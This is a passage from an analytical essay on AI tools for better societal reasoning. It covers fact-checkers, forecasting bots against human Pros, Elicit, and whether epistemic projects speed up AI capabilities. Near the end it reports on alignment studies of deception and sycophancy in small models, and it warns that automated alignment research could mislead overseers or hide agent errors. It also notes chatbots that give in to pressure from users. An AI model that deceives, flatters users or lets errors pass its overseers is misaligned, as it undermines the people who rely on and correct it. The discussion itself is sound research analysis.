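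80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* suggests that AI fact-checkers may prove more reliable and impartial than human ones. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give this some support, since an automated check agreed well with professional fact-checkers. General chatbots have a weaker record. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC reported on about 3,000 answers to news questions from four leading assistants. Journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sources. Models have improved since, so the figure is a poor guide to current accuracy, but it does show that companies were willing to release tools with that error rate and that people were willing to use them.

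A fact-checker on social media also faces pressure, because people who post false claims often reply to defend them. Naveed and Fain's test, in which a user kept pressing for a wrong answer, resembles this. Their default model was small, and larger models may resist better, but a fact-checker that yields to such pressure four times in ten would be of little use in a dispute.

Ownership matters more for fact-checkers than for most tools, because people use fact-checkers to settle disagreements. In May 2025 Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation. Users noticed because the answers were so far off the subject. A change that affected only questions about South Africa would have been much harder to notice.

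Forethought adds that automation may make this worse. Building a good tool for tracking misinformation now takes editorial judgment and subject knowledge, and responsible organisations tend to have more of both. As AI takes over that work, the main requirement becomes computing power, which anyone with money can buy. The market could then supply many fact-checkers that look similarly polished but vary widely in honesty.

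### Which tools the market supplies

80,000 Hours expects that companies might build advanced forecasting tools by default for profitable uses such as financial trading, but it sees much less commercial pressure to build systems that predict other things well, or tools for reasoning about ethics. The table extends this contrast to other tools. Its placements are judgments based on who pays for each tool and whether buyers can see its errors.

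| Tool | Who would pay | Likely supply | Market data that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts for trading | Investment funds, which keep the profit | Good, though often secret | How many firms sell their best forecasts to outsiders |
| Research assistants for law and medicine | Professionals who are liable for mistakes | Good | Error rates in real work, and whether customers leave after a bad audit |
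| Quick fact-checks by chatbots | Subscribers, advertisers and social networks | Plentiful, but of uncertain quality | Accuracy by topic, including topics that affect owners and sponsors |
| Forecasts for public policy | Governments and foundations | Late | Months between first use in finance and first use in ministries |
| Context notes and source tracing across the web | Platforms and publishers, which gain little directly | Late | How many readers keep using them, and whether platforms adopt them unprompted |
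| Reliability records for politicians and pundits | A few newsrooms | Poor | Licence fees compared with the cost of checking and lawsuits |
| Tools for ethical reasoning | Almost nobody | Poor | Whether people renew a subscription to a tool that often challenges them |

Markets can supply a good tool to one buyer without benefiting everyone. A fund that owns an excellent forecasting system profits from it only while others lack it, so the fund has a strong reason to keep it private. The public may still gain indirectly, because market prices will reflect the forecasts. But a price depends on what investors expect to earn, and it is rarely much help in predicting whether a treaty will hold or a new law will work.

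The tools in the "late" rows are the hardest to judge. Forethought writes that "the market has gaps, and needs time to work". Money and talent are pouring into AI because there are more opportunities than people to take them, so companies leave some useful products for later. Forethought doubts that anyone could bring an important application forward by decades. 80,000 Hours illustrates the delay with mRNA vaccines. Researchers had proved the underlying technology in the mid-2000s, but vaccines against COVID-19 arrived only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. Nobody could have made that vaccine before the virus appeared, which weakens the example. It is better evidence that a technology can exist for many years before a buyer urgently needs it.

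Late supply does not always do much harm. If a forecasting system built for traders also works on elections and epidemics, a ministry needs only permission and a budget to use it. The delay then comes from the ministry's own procurement, which another forecasting tool would not speed up. Sales records would help to show whether supply or demand is the problem. It is demand if companies offer policy forecasts that few agencies buy, and supply if agencies ask for forecasts that nobody offers.

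Ethical reasoning is the clearest case of undersupply. Any chatbot will discuss a moral question, but few customers would pay more for one that made them reconsider their views, and they have no ground truth for judging which of two such tools is better. If better moral judgment mainly benefits animals, foreigners or future generations, those who gain most are not customers. The lack of ground truth also hampers a charity that wants to fill the gap, because it cannot easily show that its tool is better than a flattering one. Undersupply alone is therefore not enough reason to fund these tools, because a funder also needs a reason to think that the money would produce something good.

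Public funding can also displace private work. Forethought warns that if a charity builds a tool that a company was about to build, the company may move on to something else, returning the market to where it would have been. Forethought suggests this adjustment could take a year or two, so the tool would still bring some benefit if it arrived at a crucial time. Choosing tools that the market rewards poorly reduces the problem. The table is a rough guide to which tools those are. Companies' plans would be a better guide, but outsiders rarely see them.

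Frontier developers already hold much of the data that would help show whether markets will supply truth-tracking tools. One of them could offer subscribers both its default model and a more accurate, less agreeable version, and record which one they keep. It could then show a random half of them how often each version had answered their questions correctly. If those subscribers switched to the more accurate version, published track records might be enough for the market to supply it. Otherwise, someone other than the user would have to pay for accuracy.

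## What independent projects add beside frontier developers' products

A funder can pay for a useful tool that no company plans to sell and still achieve little, because the next general model may do the same job without it. Suppose a charity spends a year on software that leads a language model through checking a statistic by finding the original study, seeing how the researchers collected the data, and comparing the wording. If a model released a few months later takes these steps whenever someone asks whether a number is right, the charity has given its users a few months of better checking, and perhaps less, since people take time to hear about a new tool.

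### Why the next model may win

The main reason to expect this is the "bitter lesson", a phrase from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Over decades of AI research, methods that can use more computation have tended to beat methods that build in human expertise. Chess programs overtook grandmasters by searching enormous numbers of positions, while attempts to write down how grandmasters think fell behind. Forethought gives the example of translation software, whose earlier generations became obsolete when deep learning arrived. Methods that rely on computation keep improving as it gets cheaper and attracts more investment, while rules written by experts stay the same and can even hold back a stronger model.

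Many epistemic tools combine a general model with a scaffold, the prompts, search tools and fixed steps that a builder puts around it. In his 2024 analysis for Forethought, Finnveden expects future forecasting systems not to follow fixed steps. They would still look up how often similar events have happened, as good human forecasters do, but move freely between that and other considerations. He thinks much of the work that improves today's tools won't matter after a couple of years.

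Frontier developers also have far more money than independent projects. 80,000 Hours counts only a handful of projects that build AI tools for better decisions, while billions of dollars go into more capable AI agents. The forecasting website Metaculus offered outside builders $50,000 in prizes in its spring 2026 tournament. Frontier developers can also work with models they have not yet released, so an outside team may finish a tool for one generation of models just as the next comes out.

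Automation makes waiting even more attractive. Forethought concedes that AI may make today's investments very easy to copy once costs have fallen. If an AI agent can write the charity's software in an afternoon next year, the charity could spend this year's money on something else and still get the tool almost for free.

### Work that survives a better model

Finnveden accepts most of this and uses it to choose projects. He recommends work that relies more on computation than on human knowledge, that others with more resources won't do better, and that informs the people who can influence how developers use AI for reasoning.

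An independent project could use AI systems to write and settle forecasting questions. One system writes questions about tomorrow's news, others forecast the answers, and another reads the next day's paper and scores the forecasts. This produces training data, and more computation produces more of it. A better general model would write better questions, so it would improve the project instead of replacing it.

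Independent projects can also lay the groundwork for "past-casting", which tests a forecasting method on past events with a model that doesn't know how they turned out. This would be the quickest way to learn which methods work over long periods, since forecasts of future events can take ten years to check. But it's hard to be sure when a web page was written, and publishers sometimes update old articles in ways that reveal what happened later. Finnveden notes that Halawi and colleagues solved the problem by using only a few websites with reliable dates, which cut their system off from most of the web. A cleaner solution would be to train a model on text in chronological order. No developer will risk that in an expensive training run without smaller trials first, so those trials have to start early.

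These guidelines partly conflict, because rich companies can do better at any project that improves with more computation. Finnveden advises against research on training models with synthetic data because capabilities researchers will pursue it anyway, even though it would help past-casting a great deal. That leaves a fairly narrow range of projects that benefit from computation but are of little interest to the companies that own most of it.

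A project that fails these tests may still be useful. People who worked on a tool can improve the next one faster. Forethought argues that even a scaffold that the next generation of models will make obsolete can be worthwhile if it is in use during the critical period, or if people use it to produce data that stays useful. Forethought estimates that speed-ups range from a few weeks to years, but a funder also needs to know when the speed-up would come.

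### A bottleneck that keeps moving

In April 2026 Forethought argued that independent builders have an opening. Two years earlier, model quality had been the main limit on epistemic tools. Forethought thinks many useful tools would work with 2026 models, and that the only reason some don't exist is that nobody has put serious effort into building them. On this view, a small team can do the development work that is needed.

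Forethought does not expect the opening to last. As AI systems take over software development and research, anyone with enough computing power will be able to turn it into a strong tool quickly. It expects three other shortages to matter more by then:

- Computing power, which favours rich companies and governments.
- Adoption and trust, because an excellent tool does nothing if the people who need it don't use it.
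- Ground truth, because builders can't push a tool to excellence without some way to measure it. Human judges can fill the gap, but they become the expensive part of the work once AI does the rest.

AI assistance makes it easy for a small team to build a tool today, but it will also make it easy for others to copy the tool later, so the same trend is a reason both for and against building it. Forethought favors building anyway because, if capabilities arrive in quick succession, people may need the tool before it becomes trivial to build. Someone who does not expect capabilities to arrive that way has much less reason to build early.

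### What a lead is worth

A simple formula brings these considerations together:

V = L × s × b × p

V is the expected benefit of the project, and p is the chance that it succeeds. L is the lead, the number of months between when people start using the project's tool and when they would otherwise have started using an equally good one. The tool reaches a share s of the relevant decisions. The monthly benefit, b, is what the tool would be worth if it reached all of those decisions, compared with the best alternative people already have.

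Suppose a charity wants to build a service that forecasts disease outbreaks for health ministries. All the figures below are illustrative.

| | Tool overtaken after four months | Tool that lasts two years |
|---|---|---|
| Months of lead (L) | 4 | 24 |
| Share of decisions reached (s) | 5% | 5% |
| Benefit per month at full reach (b) | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance of success (p) | 40% | 40% |
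| Expected benefit (V) | $0.8 million | $4.8 million |

If the service costs $1 million to build, the charity loses money on the short-lived tool and gets almost five times its money back on the durable one. Slow adoption takes a larger share of the short-lived tool's value. If ministries take three months to start using the service, the short-lived tool has one useful month left and is worth $200,000, while the durable tool is still worth $4.2 million.

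The short-lived tool would be worth more than the two-year one if its four months were more than six times as valuable as ordinary ones, which is easy to imagine in a pandemic. Tools also often last because few people want to buy them, and a two-year tool that reached only 1% of decisions would be worth $0.96 million, hardly more than the short-lived one.

Forethought predicts shortages of development effort, trust and ground truth, each of which affects a different part of the formula. More development effort now lengthens the lead, the number of decisions the tool is used for depends on trust, and without ground truth nobody can tell whether the monthly benefit is positive. The formula leaves out harm and compounding, where one tool makes the next arrive sooner. 80,000 Hours uses compounding to defend work that others soon overtake, since an early project may bring the next milestone forward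 by attracting investors or teaching people something.

### AI forecasting from 2024 to 2026

Forecasting offers the best record for testing these ideas, because events settle every question and general models have competed directly with specialised systems. Metaculus has run tournaments for AI "bots" since 2024. In most of them, a team of its best human forecasters (Pros) answered some of the same questions without letting the bots see their forecasts. Metaculus then compared the Pros with a team of the leading bots. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(p/q), where p is the probability the bots gave to the outcome that occurred and q is the probability the Pros gave it. Zero means the teams did equally well. If the Pros had given the outcome 50%, a score of −20 would mean the bots had given it about 41%.

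Metaculus also entered simple bots of its own, most of which gave a general model some recent news and one standard prompt. They show roughly what a developer's model can do with little help.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros | Best place of Metaculus' own bots |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 4th |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 6th |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 1st |
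| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 2nd |
| Fall 2025 | – | 10th |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | Below 10th |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | – |

The first four tournaments went much as the bitter lesson predicts. In early 2025, a simple bot using OpenAI's o1 model won, beating every purpose-built system from outside builders. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, the choice of model mattered more than anything else builders did in that period. Careful prompting could not make an older model match a new one.

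Then specialised systems pulled ahead. By autumn 2025, 34 of 39 builders surveyed were using a frontier model, and Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* found that scaffolds made much more difference once nearly all builders used one. The five best bots beat the same kind of model without a scaffold by 5 to 11 points per question. General models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold equalled about nine months of progress, with a range of six to twelve months depending on the bot. Metaculus reported that in spring 2026, for the first time, none of the simple bots made the top ten.

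The gap to the Pros almost closed at the same time. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the Pros' remaining lead of 0.26 points could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot.

### What closed the gap

Better general models account for much of the bots' performance, since every leading bot relies on them. Scaffolds improved performance further, partly by using more computation. In the survey, prize winners made about 28 calls to a language model for each question, compared with 7 for the others, and 86% of winners combined several forecasts into one. The top fifteen spent about $1.40 per question. Some helpful features came from human knowledge of forecasting, such as working out base rates explicitly and refusing to give extreme probabilities. These are correlations from a small survey, and winners may differ from losers in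 other ways. The choice of search tool seemed to make little difference, as eleven simple bots in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* used the same model with different search tools and scored about the same.

Robert de Neufville, a human forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, changed his mind along similar lines. In 2025 he wrote that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, partly because they lacked judgment. He now thinks people use judgment largely as a substitute for analysis they don't have time to do (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). An AI system can do in half an hour what would take him a week, including reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. His job may make him more enthusiastic, but the tournament scores support his view.

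Results on a separate benchmark, ForecastBench, support the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found several systems statistically level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The leader, a specialised system from the start-up Cassi, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and has one model weigh the forecasts of several others. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, which train their own models, were close behind.

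The human side of that comparison is weak. The Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that current AI systems are being compared with people who last took part two years ago. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in this objection, but the Institute also says that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. *The copier line* adds that the superforecasters' score on questions from prediction markets is based on only 57 settled questions, which together count as much as 521 questions about published statistics. The Metaculus result is stronger evidence of near-parity, because the Pros there answered the same new questions as the bots.

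### How much any one forecasting project added

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported in July 2026 that several people in the field thought specialised systems led general models by more than nine months. By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, put the lead at about six months and expected general models to match top humans by the end of the year. In the illustration above, a lead of six to nine months would be worth between $1.2 million and $1.8 million.

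But that lead belongs to specialised systems as a group, and a single project also competes with the others. The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots, including Metaculus' own. In the autumn 2025 survey, the time builders spent on their bots had almost no correlation with their scores. Some of the top ten took less than 40 hours to build, and others more than four months of full-time work. If one good builder had stayed away, another would probably have done nearly as well within weeks. Several of the leaders are companies, and one founder told Astral Codex Ten that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi. A charity that paid for one more forecasting bot would mostly have duplicated work that trading profits already funded.

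The group's lead could also lose its value. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who are sceptical of the more dramatic predictions about AI, expect that AI will never forecast political events much better than trained people, because so much of what happens is random. If they are right, specialised systems will soon reach that limit and general models will catch up with them. Nine months of extra progress would then add almost no accuracy.

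Advocates of epistemic AI care most about questions that these tournaments hardly cover. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how a policy would change crime rates if a government adopted it, and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Forecasts of AI progress have also been poor. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year. Specialised systems' advantages in forecasting elections and share prices may not carry over to such questions. An independent project on conditional questions would have fewer competitors, but also less ground truth to learn from.

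The tournaments also measure a tool's accuracy, not how many decisions it informed. In one case, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten asked two specialised systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing AI, with a technical way of checking data centres. One answered 1% and the other 2.2%. Alexander, who supports a movement working for such a treaty, decided that the question was outside what the systems were good at. He may be right, but he admits that he rejected their forecast the first time it really challenged his view of the world. This fits Forethought's expectation that once tools are accurate enough, lack of trust will limit their use.

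Finnveden's tests for durable work have held up rather well. Better models replaced the hand-tuned prompts of 2024 within months. Leaked information, a problem he wanted people to start on early, is still unsolved. In 2024 Phan and colleagues reported that their system had slightly beaten the human crowd on 177 past Metaculus questions, but Halawi found that the result did not hold on other questions, and later articles may have leaked some of the answers. In 2026 Forethought still thought that models trained only on text from before a fixed date might be the most useful near-term investment in forecasting. Finnveden's expectation that fixed steps would disappear has not come true yet, since Cassi's system still follows stages its builders designed.

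Such leads are hard to plan around because people disagree so much about when general models will catch up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reports that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. A funder who agreed with Silver would have wrongly expected a specialised tool to keep its lead for many years.

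### Elicit and the research agents

Forecasting systems mostly came from people who wanted to win tournaments or make money, but the people who built Elicit, a research assistant that came out of Ought, wanted to make AI safer. Elicit was already helping researchers review scientific papers in 2022, and it became a separate company in 2023.

The large developers later released their own research agents, Google at the end of 2024 and OpenAI in February 2025, both called Deep Research. These agents search the web for several minutes, read what they find and write a report with sources. They work on almost any subject and come with a general subscription, so they are the kind of competitor to be expected from the bitter lesson.

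By this dating, Elicit had a lead of at most two to three years, about as long as the durable tool in the illustration. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, it could already summarise a pasted-in paper, though it could not reliably find real ones. If Ought had never started, another start-up might have built a similar assistant in 2023. That would cut Elicit's lead to a year or so, but nobody can know whether it would have happened.

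The lead also came early relative to the critical period. Researchers used Elicit to review papers in years when governments and companies were making few of the decisions that advocates worry about most. Each month of the lead may have helped science substantially but AI safety only a little.

Elicit is still in business, which is some evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that a general agent would immediately make the specialised tool worthless. Some customers presumably value a service that shows which paper each finding came from. But a company can also survive because its customers are used to it, or because it serves a small group well. To learn whether Elicit is more accurate than a current general agent, someone would have to ask researchers to do the same review with each tool, then have experts count the studies each one missed or misreported.

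Ought's ideas may have had more influence than its product. Checking each step of an AI system's reasoning is part of scalable oversight, which Finnveden lists among the projects most likely to last. If Ought persuaded developers to work on scalable oversight sooner, that could matter more than all of Elicit's literature searches, but the product's history doesn't show whether Ought did so. Users wanted to see sources anyway, so developers might have added them without hearing of Ought.

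The product illustrates a compromise that independent projects may face. Literature reviews have paying customers, and people can check the answers against the original papers, which helps a small company survive beside much larger ones. But Finnveden gives a tool that automatically finds and combines medical trials as an example of one that is not ambitious enough. He argues that such a tool could do its job perfectly and still do little to speed up the strategic thinking he wants AI to help with.

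## Whether epistemic AI speeds up dangerous capabilities

A tool that only finds and combines medical trials would do little outside medicine. An AI system's ability to reason well about strategy, however, would also help it run a company, fight a war or plan AI research. An ambitious epistemic project might therefore bring forward the systems it is meant to help people prepare for, even if nobody used its tools to cause harm.

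### Learning from little data

Current AI systems learn much less from each example than people do, and make up for it by training on far more examples. This works in games, mathematics and coding, where a computer can mark millions of attempts. It works badly in philosophy and long-term strategy, the subjects where advocates of epistemic AI most want help, because examples are scarce and nobody can mark them quickly.

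One solution would be to build AI that learns from as little data as a person does. But this would improve AI wherever data are scarce, and it might remove one of the main limits on what AI can do.

Wei Dai hopes that strategically competent AI could help bring about a pause. In 2026, Dai asked Goldhaber whether AI could reason well in data-scarce fields without becoming much more capable in general and, if not, how to keep people who work on good reasoning from succeeding before the world is ready in other areas, such as alignment.

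Goldhaber replied that there were three ways to make good reasoning outpace general progress. Developers could change how efficiently models learn, the approach that worries Dai. They could invest heavily in curated data and feedback on good reasoning in "fuzzy" fields. Or they could build extensive scaffolding around existing models, such as structured debates between AI agents. Goldhaber thinks this scaffolding is less likely to make the models themselves more capable. He also liked curated feedback but had no examples ready.

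Scaffolding is the safest of these answers. It can combine and check what models already produce, but it may not supply judgment they all lack. People can also reuse it for harm, since a debate setup that improves a policy forecast might also improve a plan for a cyberattack.

### Better forecasts make better plans

A planning agent has to think of several actions, predict the result of each, and choose the one that best serves its goal. Better predictions improve its choices whatever the goal is, which is why 80,000 Hours warns that work on forecasting might dangerously improve AI planning.

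Suppose an agent has to complete ten steps in a row. At each step it chooses between an action that works 95% of the time and one that works 75% of the time. If it chooses at random, each step works 85% of the time, and the whole plan succeeds about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). If a forecasting tool lets it pick the better action nine times in ten, each step works 93% of the time and the plan succeeds about 48% of the time.

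Forecasting in tournaments is only loosely related to planning, because the bots mostly predict events they cannot influence. A planner needs conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if someone took a particular action, and AI systems have done worse on those. But a minister choosing between two policies needs conditional forecasts too, so the kind of forecasting that would most improve human decisions would also most improve an AI agent's plans.

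### Understanding the world and building technology

The main reason to think good reasoning can advance separately comes from Finnveden's 2024 analysis for Forethought, which distinguishes understanding the world from building technology. Finnveden sees four typical differences between the two. The table illustrates them with a team designing a battery and a team judging whether a treaty will hold.

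| Difference | Designing a battery | Judging whether a treaty will hold |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | A laboratory test shows within days whether a design works | The answer may take ten years, and there is only one treaty |
| Precise models | Equations describe much of the chemistry | No equation predicts what a future government will do |
| Modularity | Specialists can work on separate parts | Someone has to combine history, law, economics and military facts |
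| Politics | Few people care which design wins | Many readers want a particular answer |

Because of these differences, the two kinds of work benefit from different methods. Correcting for political bias is valuable to the treaty team and nearly useless to the battery team. The same is true of breaking a disputed argument into steps that people can check, because the battery team can run a test instead. An AI system that tries thousands of battery designs, meanwhile, learns little about diplomacy.

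Finnveden acknowledges exceptions to all four differences. Weather forecasters, for example, are trying to understand the world, yet they have both precise equations and daily feedback. He says only that the differences may create opportunities to advance one kind of work without the other. He suspects, but is not confident, that it would be good for understanding to advance faster, because he fears that new technology could cause accidents or be misused.

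AI research doesn't fit the distinction well. Finnveden counts it as building, and much of it gives quick feedback, since developers can easily test whether a change makes a program faster. But a company can afford very few of its largest training runs, and choosing what to try in them means weighing scattered evidence, much as the treaty team does. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that all normal science depends heavily on conceptual work. If so, it would take some luck for feedback from experiments to produce a good AI scientist, and companies will face market pressure to make AI good at conceptual work too. Epistemic projects would then improve a skill that frontier developers badly want.

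Finnveden's partial answer is that some projects make an AI system's existing knowledge usable without adding much to it. A system trained to predict share prices, for example, might develop excellent methods and interesting theories about the economy, but its developer would see only the predicted prices. Scalable oversight could help people get at these methods and theories. Finnveden expects practice on forecasting and strategy to raise models' abilities and also make hidden abilities easier to use. On balance, he thinks this would leave people with slightly less hidden ability to worry about, though he is not fully confident of that.

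### An example of where to stop

One of Finnveden's favourite projects is past-casting, which tests forecasting methods on past events. Testing forecasts over a century would require a model that knows nothing about the last hundred years, and Finnveden thinks most of its training text would have to be synthetic, meaning written by other AI models. However, he does not recommend research on pre-training with synthetic data, because he thinks it would be very useful for AI capabilities in general and expects capabilities researchers to do it anyway.

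He suggests working instead on the narrower question of how to stop the models that write the synthetic text from leaking information about the present into it. Few people would need the answer except those who want a model that lacks knowledge of recent history. The usable rule here is to leave the general ingredient to others and work on the part that only the epistemic tool needs.

The rule is harder to apply when nobody knows what a project will discover. Finnveden recommends trying out training models on text in chronological order, which would also help past-casting. But he asks whether this might make models more capable, because a model that is always predicting text from later than anything it has trained on can rely less on memorisation. A team would have to run the trial to find out.

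His two reasons for avoiding synthetic data also weaken each other. If capabilities researchers will soon solve the problem anyway, one more small team hardly speeds them up and mainly wastes its effort. The team does serious harm only if it finds something that others would have missed for a long time. It is therefore hard to argue that a given project is both redundant and dangerous.

### How much a small project adds

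Forethought argues in its appendices that some applications, such as automated negotiation tools, are peripheral to AI progress. These tools could speed up AI progress by adding to hype and attracting investment, or slow it down by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small. Forethought is more cautious about automating research, because progress in one area may spill over into others.

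For applications with larger spillovers, Forethought would weigh the benefit of having the tool earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if not building it delayed AI as a whole. It adds that the loss from giving up useful applications will grow as they come to matter more.

80,000 Hours replies that any hype from these projects is insignificant compared with the billions of dollars already going into general AI. It also advises choosing safer tools, such as fact-checkers, over those that rely on strategic planning or persuasion, and says that some speed-up could be worth accepting if the tools really help.

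Suppose a project costs $10 million and the AI industry spends $100 billion a year. If the project contributes to general AI progress in proportion to its budget, it brings that progress forward by about 53 minutes. Suppose also that the project's tool lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, and that each month of lost preparation raises it by 0.1 points. The project then lowers the risk overall if it speeds up general AI by less than about three days. Someone who thinks that institutions, not capabilities, set the pace of AI's effects might think a lost month adds less risk, and so accept a larger speed-up.

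This calculation works well for hype and ordinary engineering, where influence depends roughly on money, but badly for ideas. If the same project discovered a training method that brought general progress forward by a month, the harm would be ten times the benefit. Pointing to the size of the budget therefore answers the objection for a tool that tracks politicians' promises, but it does not address Dai's worry about a discovery.

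### Whether judgment lags behind checkable skills

If judgment and checkable skills can advance separately, AI systems should now be much better at tasks a computer can score than at tasks it cannot score. Two experiments from Anthropic's fellowship programme, both published in August 2026, suggest that they are.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Claude Opus 4.8 to build AI agents that do alignment research. The agents tried to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

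The score for each benchmark was (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*), where *s* is the trained model's result, *b* is the untrained model's result and 1 is a perfect result. A score of 0.5 means that the method closed half of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which falls to zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but it could miss drops of around ten points.

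For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers on seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own direction.

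The comparison gives the agents an advantage, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But in practice, agents would also make many attempts and keep the best. When an attempt takes half an hour on one chip and produces a score, AI can make up for mediocre guesses by trying many of them.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on judging proposals for AI safety research, a skill that has no such score. Ten safety researchers rated proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs in which one researcher confidently and clearly preferred one proposal to the other. Ratings from other researchers matched these preferences about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time and the weakest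 about 41%, where guessing would give 50%.

Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, even though they were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents.

The test is small, so each model's score could be off by about ten points, and even Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance. The human figure also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion. Commenters on *TASTE* objected that the models had no chance to discuss the proposals, and a member of the team accepted that a fairer conclusion would compare models with pairs of researchers after a discussion. The benchmark also records which proposals researchers liked, not which ones would have worked.

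*IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to an independent check. It compared more than 90,000 proposals, which six models wrote based on literature up to 2025, with papers that researchers published in 2026. The models took up much the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. In blind ratings by experts, AI proposals trailed human ones most on expected success. AI proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, so the models do not seem to have found good ideas that people had overlooked.

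Good judgment doesn't seem to come automatically with general ability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capabilities. But the agents that Chen and colleagues built found good methods when they had a score to guide them. So the gap between ability and judgment seems to depend largely on whether anyone can check the answer.

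Advocates can take this as good news, because it suggests that improving hard-to-check judgment requires separate work beyond general AI progress. A critic can reply that judgment may be the main thing AI systems still lack as researchers, so supplying it would remove the last obstacle to automated AI research. The experiments are consistent with both readings, because they show that the gap exists but not how closing it would affect AI progress.

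It is also dangerous to leave a gap between AI's ability to produce research and our ability to evaluate it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could convince people that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if the AI agents are not deliberately sabotaging the work. Chen and colleagues note that on tasks that are hard to supervise, human judgment is flawed and can miss an agent's errors. Such errors will multiply if agents get better at producing research while nobody gets better at evaluating it.

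### A benchmark that developers can train on

TASTE itself drew this objection from a commenter, who wrote that it was almost the same as a benchmark for general research taste, which Anthropic could use to improve its models. The TASTE team replied that developers will build benchmarks for checkable research anyway, and that it is unclear how far improvement on one hard-to-check benchmark carries over to others. If it carried over easily, models would probably be much stronger already.

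The team also conceded two risks in its reply. Judgment may transfer more easily in future, and a large collection of such benchmarks would help developers find the training methods that transfer best. Capabilities researchers could also use the method for collecting reliable ratings, though the team expected safety researchers to use it much more.

The experiment also gives some idea of whether curated feedback, the route Goldhaber liked, would be practical. Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' preferences. This helped some models but not others, and the models often drew crude lessons from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Collecting the ratings took researchers about 90 hours, or roughly an hour for each of the 92 pairs. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, a million pairs would cost about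 $150 million. A frontier developer could afford that, but few charities could, and a developer would have a strong incentive to use the data to improve its general models.

### Which tools add most to general capability

The list below ranks kinds of work by how much general capability each is likely to add, from least to most. The ranking is a judgment based on whether the work requires better models or only better use of existing ones, and on how many other tasks the result would help with.

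| Kind of work | How it could add to general capability | Likely addition |
|---|---|---|
| Context notes, source tracing and reliability records | Existing models collect and check facts, so there is little to reuse elsewhere | Very small |
| Scaffolds that forecast public events | Agents could consult the forecasts, and some techniques would work on other tasks | Small |
| Scenario planning and strategic advice | Better conditional forecasts improve any agent's plans | Moderate |
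| Scalable oversight | Better supervision lets developers train models in fields without ground truth | Moderate, with large safety benefits |
| Benchmarks and curated feedback for hard-to-check judgment | Developers can train on them | Uncertain, and large if judgment transfers |
| AI systems that do open-ended research | They could work on AI itself | Large |
| Training methods that need less data or use synthetic text | They would improve every later model | Very large |

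How a team builds a tool can matter as much as what the tool does. For example, a strategic adviser that combines existing models belongs in the middle of the table, but one that depends on a new method for learning from scarce data belongs at the bottom.

The ranking is awkward for advocates because the safest tools are not the ones that would help most with the decisions they care about. Source tracing can show that a politician misquoted a report on AI risk, but a government cannot use it to find out whether a rival would keep its side of a treaty. Funders can largely ignore the capability objection for fact-checking tools, but for strategic advice and curated feedback they need to ask what else the work would improve and who would have access to it. The TASTE team shares its data only with AI safety researchers who request it, but two of its three members work at Anthropic, which trains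 frontier models.

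## Misuse, misplaced trust and misleading tools

An epistemic tool can do harm even if it adds nothing to general AI capability. It could help one group at the expense of everyone else, or mislead its users without anyone noticing. A flawed tool that became popular early could also be hard to replace. When critics worry that the work speeds up AI progress, advocates can point to the field's small budgets, but that does not answer these dangers, which grow as the tools succeed.

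### When one side has better foresight

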